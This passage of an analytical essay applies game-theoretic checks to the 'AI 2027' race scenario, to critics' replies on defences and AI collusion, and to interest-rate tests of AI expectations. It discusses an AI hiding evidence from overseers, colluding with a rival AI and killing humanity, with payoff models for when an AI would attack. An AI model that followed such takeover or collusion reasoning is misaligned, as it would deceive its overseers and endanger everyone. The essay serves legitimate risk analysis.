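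That conclusion is tentative, and two of their own qualifications weaken it. The hypothesis concerns unlimited optimization, which may be unachievable, and researchers may be able to split the problem into parts that simpler models can handle. The conditions also apply only to this argument. *A Basic Economics-Style Model* fails the first condition because "kill" is an action the AI can choose, so it can't show that goals are hard to specify. It can still show what an AI with a given goal would do if killing took no resources.

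### A procedure for checking an argument

These steps work for a formal model or an argument in prose:

1. List the primitives, with quantities and dates where possible.
2. Mark any premise that is really an outcome.
3. Name the solution concept, or say what else decides which outcome counts as the prediction.
4. Derive the result, asking at each step whether anyone would do better by choosing differently.
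5. Change one primitive at a time and derive the result again.
6. Look for other equilibria.
7. State what would count against each part.

People often skip the fourth step. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026) describes people who subtract data-centre construction from recent American growth and conclude that growth would be much lower without it. They assume that the workers and materials would otherwise sit idle.

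People have long disagreed about the last step. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book predicting extinction makes no testable predictions about AIs weaker than superintelligence. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. A commenter replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, and that a logical argument can justify concern without experiments.

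Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for predictions, but if AIs that would certainly fail to take over haven't plotted to do so, that is weak evidence about AIs that might succeed. Nobody can safely test a claim about takeover as a whole, but people can test many of its parts, such as whether training produces the aims that developers intended.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The story has two endings, and humans die out in the one where the AI race continues.

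By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any person. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice. China offers large concessions for a pause, and the president refuses.

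In 2028 America and China let their AIs run vast new zones of robot factories. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both AIs with one called Consensus-1, which is meant to serve everybody but actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. In mid-2030 it finds people in the way and kills nearly all of them with a dozen diseases that spread quietly until a chemical spray makes them deadly.

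The table sorts the main premises and suggests evidence against each.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AIs improve from superhuman coders to superintelligence in about nine months | Technology, given what companies spend | Research slows for lack of computing power, however many AI researchers there are |
| OpenBrain's AIs want to keep growing and don't care about people | Preferences | AIs trained in the same way keep the intended aims in tests they can't recognize |
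| People can't establish what the AIs want | Information | Tools for reading an AI's internals reliably find aims that researchers have planted |
| The AIs can build a successor that keeps their deal | Technology | AIs repeatedly fail to give a successor chosen aims |
| OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite the warnings | Outcome | Companies with similar evidence and close rivals stop |
| No trustworthy AI is close enough to protect people | Outcome | Several companies stay close to the leader, and one has an AI that passes the tests |
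| Defences against disease are still weak in 2030 | Outcome | Cities install good defences from independent suppliers |
| The diseases can kill nearly everyone | Technology, given the defences | Outbreaks die out where air filtering and rapid testing are common |

The story was written one period at a time, drawing on trends, expert advice and about 25 tabletop exercises. This is a reasonable way to explore events that move too fast for everyone to adjust, but it has no formal solution concept, which would give a rule for excluding other moves. We can add such a rule by asking whether each party's choice is its best, given what it knows and what it expects the others to do later. This test is close to subgame-perfect equilibrium.

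Suppose an AI takeover would do America 100 units of harm, losing the lead to China would do 30, and a pause would give China the lead with probability 80%. The expected harm from pausing is then 0.8 × 30 = 24, so the committee should continue if it puts the chance of a takeover below 24%. With circumstantial evidence, some members' honest estimates could be above that figure and others' below it. If China were two years behind and a pause had only a 10% chance of giving it the lead, the threshold would be 3%.

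The president's refusal of China's offer is harder to explain. Under an enforceable treaty, the US would lose almost no ground to China by pausing, so refusing makes sense only if officials see hardly any danger or expect to gain a great deal from winning. In the story, Agent-5 keeps alarming evidence from the committee and promises a decisive victory in the arms race. The refusal therefore depends heavily on the AI controlling what officials know.

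Suppose the AI values sole control at 100, sharing the world with people at 90, and a failed attack at 0, because people would shut it down. It then attacks only if its chance of success is above 90%. In December 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. By 2030 its successor has the robots, the factories and the politicians' trust, and success is nearly certain. The attack follows from these premises if the outcomes in the table also hold.

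### Would better defences stop it?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's technology for the sake of argument but asks why only one side uses it. In the scenario, AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people face an engineered plague in 2030 with roughly today's protection. This resembles a contest in which the attacker has new technology and the defender has not yet adjusted to it.

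Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick detection and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so even measles would stop spreading or come close. If each case led to only 0.9 more, the outbreak would die out after about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cases for each person infected directly. An AI trying to infect everyone would then have to infect about a tenth of the population itself, which is difficult to do quietly.

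Buterin calls the argument speculative and admits that these measures wouldn't stop *mirror life* (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized drones. An AI would also presumably design its diseases to get past whatever defences it found. But the argument doesn't depend on a perfect defence, because the AI in the example above would leave people alive if defences brought its chance of success below 90%.

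Buterin's argument also has outcomes among its premises. It requires that Consensus-1 doesn't control all the local authorities that run the defences, can't hack those defences, and can't talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin expects AI tools to find nearly all the flaws in critical software before release, and wants everyone to have a personal AI that checks what other AIs tell them. This requires somebody to build that personal AI, and the AI to be loyal.

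Kokotajlo (2025) makes this his main reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the race ending of AI 2027, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain and its Chinese rival absorb or crush their competitors, so nearly all new technology comes from misaligned AIs. These AIs could fund many impressive defence projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

Tom Davidson, a commenter, suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence, ask human experts for theirs, and become suspicious if the AI had missed something good. Kokotajlo expects this to fail because people would disagree about what the omission meant, just as the public can't agree on whether OpenAI's failure to adopt particular reforms is sinister. Davidson's test would work better for ideas with a measurable result, such as an air filter, than for ideas whose value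 only the AI could judge.

Kokotajlo also says that resisting one attack isn't enough. Even if France kept its power grid running, it would still have to beat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies. In the example, a failed attack might leave the AI with 80 instead of 0. Attacking would then be worth more than 90 whenever the chance of success is above 50%, so Buterin's defences would have to be much better to deter the AI.

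Even a successful defence with better air filters would only keep people alive, without putting them back in control. In the story, people lose their last plausible chance of control at the end of 2027, more than two years before the attack.

Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than the story, which he kept simple partly for length. He agrees that slower progress would leave more room for defence, that opposing open-source AI carries risks, and that building a single dominant AI shouldn't be the only plan. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

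He thinks a six-month lead is probably too large for defenders to overcome, whereas Davidson thinks it might not matter, because new factories and equipment take years to build. The answer depends on what the lead is in. If robot factories double every year, as *AI 2027* roughly assumes for 2028, a six-month lead means 41% more factories. If they double every month, it means 64 times as many. In research, Agent-4 makes a year of progress every week, so a six-month lead at that pace would equal 26 years of progress, although *AI 2027* predicts that any one kind of AI would run into limits well before then. Both men could be right, because the defenders could be close behind in factories but too far behind in research to catch up.

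### Would the AIs side with each other?

The story also assumes that the American and Chinese AIs make a deal against people. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, expects misaligned AIs in general to do this, much as *A Basic Economics-Style Model* does. Davidson asks why one of the AIs wouldn't side with people and report the others.

Suppose two AIs can each plot or report the other. If both plot, they have an 80% chance of winning 100 and splitting it, which is worth 40 to each. If only one reports, people reward it with 20 and shut the other down, leaving it with 0. If both report, each gets 10. Each AI does better by doing what it expects the other to do, so both plotting and both reporting are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Each AI plots only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to plot.

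If people offered 50 to an AI that reported alone, or 25 each if both reported, each AI would do better by reporting, whatever the other did. Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer that much. Davidson answers that people can make promises through courts they are committed to upholding, and that an AI planning to break the law is a less reliable partner. A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks no such deal could work, because people couldn't verify that a superintelligence was keeping its side or trust any tool it gave them for checking.

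The race ending therefore describes one equilibrium among several. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores another, with two strong American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. It also differs from the original scenario in a second respect, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of closer rivals.

### What the new forecasts change

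*AI 2027* notes that its authors' median estimates for when AI would match people ranged from 2028 to 2035 at publication. They named the story after the single year they thought most likely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measures they could quantify was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July.

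Then METR published its estimate of how much research at Anthropic had sped up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that because of AI, progress there is now 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4%. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

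This is evidence for the first premise in the table, about how quickly AIs improve. It provides almost no direct evidence about what the AIs will want or whether they would collude. It bears indirectly on the premises about defence, because faster progress leaves less time to install filters, repair software and develop trustworthy rivals. Kokotajlo and Buterin both accept that connection. Faster progress also makes the committee's problem more urgent, but the update is a forecast of what happens without a deliberate slowdown, so it can't be used to predict whether anyone will choose to slow down.

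### Can markets test the argument?

Yglesias reports that by September 2026 Cowen was asking people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replies that they already have, by advising people to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, work at Anthropic for its stock and bet that share prices would rise quickly.

People who fear powerful AI and people who expect it to be wonderful would make the same bets. An investor might think there is a 50% chance that AI makes a share worth ten times as much and a 50% chance that it kills everyone. Money is useless if everyone dies, so the investor buys the share, just as an optimist would. These bets can show whether someone expects powerful AI or thinks AI is a bubble, but not whether they expect powerful AI to turn out well.

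In 2023, Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a test based on interest rates. They argued that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Because long-term rates were low, the three concluded that markets weren't expecting either outcome in the next few decades.

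The theory behind the test is the *Ramsey rule*:

real interest rate = impatience + (c × expected growth)

Impatience is how much less people value the future simply because it comes later. The number c measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, c is 1 and people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, the rate is 3%. If they instead expect 10% annual growth for the next 30 years, the rate is 11%. A 3% annual risk of extinction would have roughly the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to impatience, raising the rate in the first example from 3% to 6%.

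These differences are large enough to bet on. A bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years is worth about $412 at an interest rate of 3% and $44 at 11%. An investor who was sure that others would soon expect 10% growth could borrow such bonds, sell them now and buy them back later for a fraction of the price.

But the test combines a belief about technology with a theory of how people respond to it. Suppose the real rate is 2.5%. That fits expected growth of 1.5% if c is 1, or 10% if c is 0.15. A c that low is implausible, but the rule could fail in more believable ways. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Most of the growth may go to a few people who would save it anyway. Investors who expect a boom in 20 years may be unwilling to hold a losing bet until then.

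A rise in the rate would be just as ambiguous, since governments can also push rates up by borrowing more. This is why Sumner warns against reasoning from a price change.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which covers a shorter period, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, that means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Somebody who is sure the releases made rapid growth more likely would have to conclude that investors misjudged them or that the model is wrong, and the bond yields can't show which.
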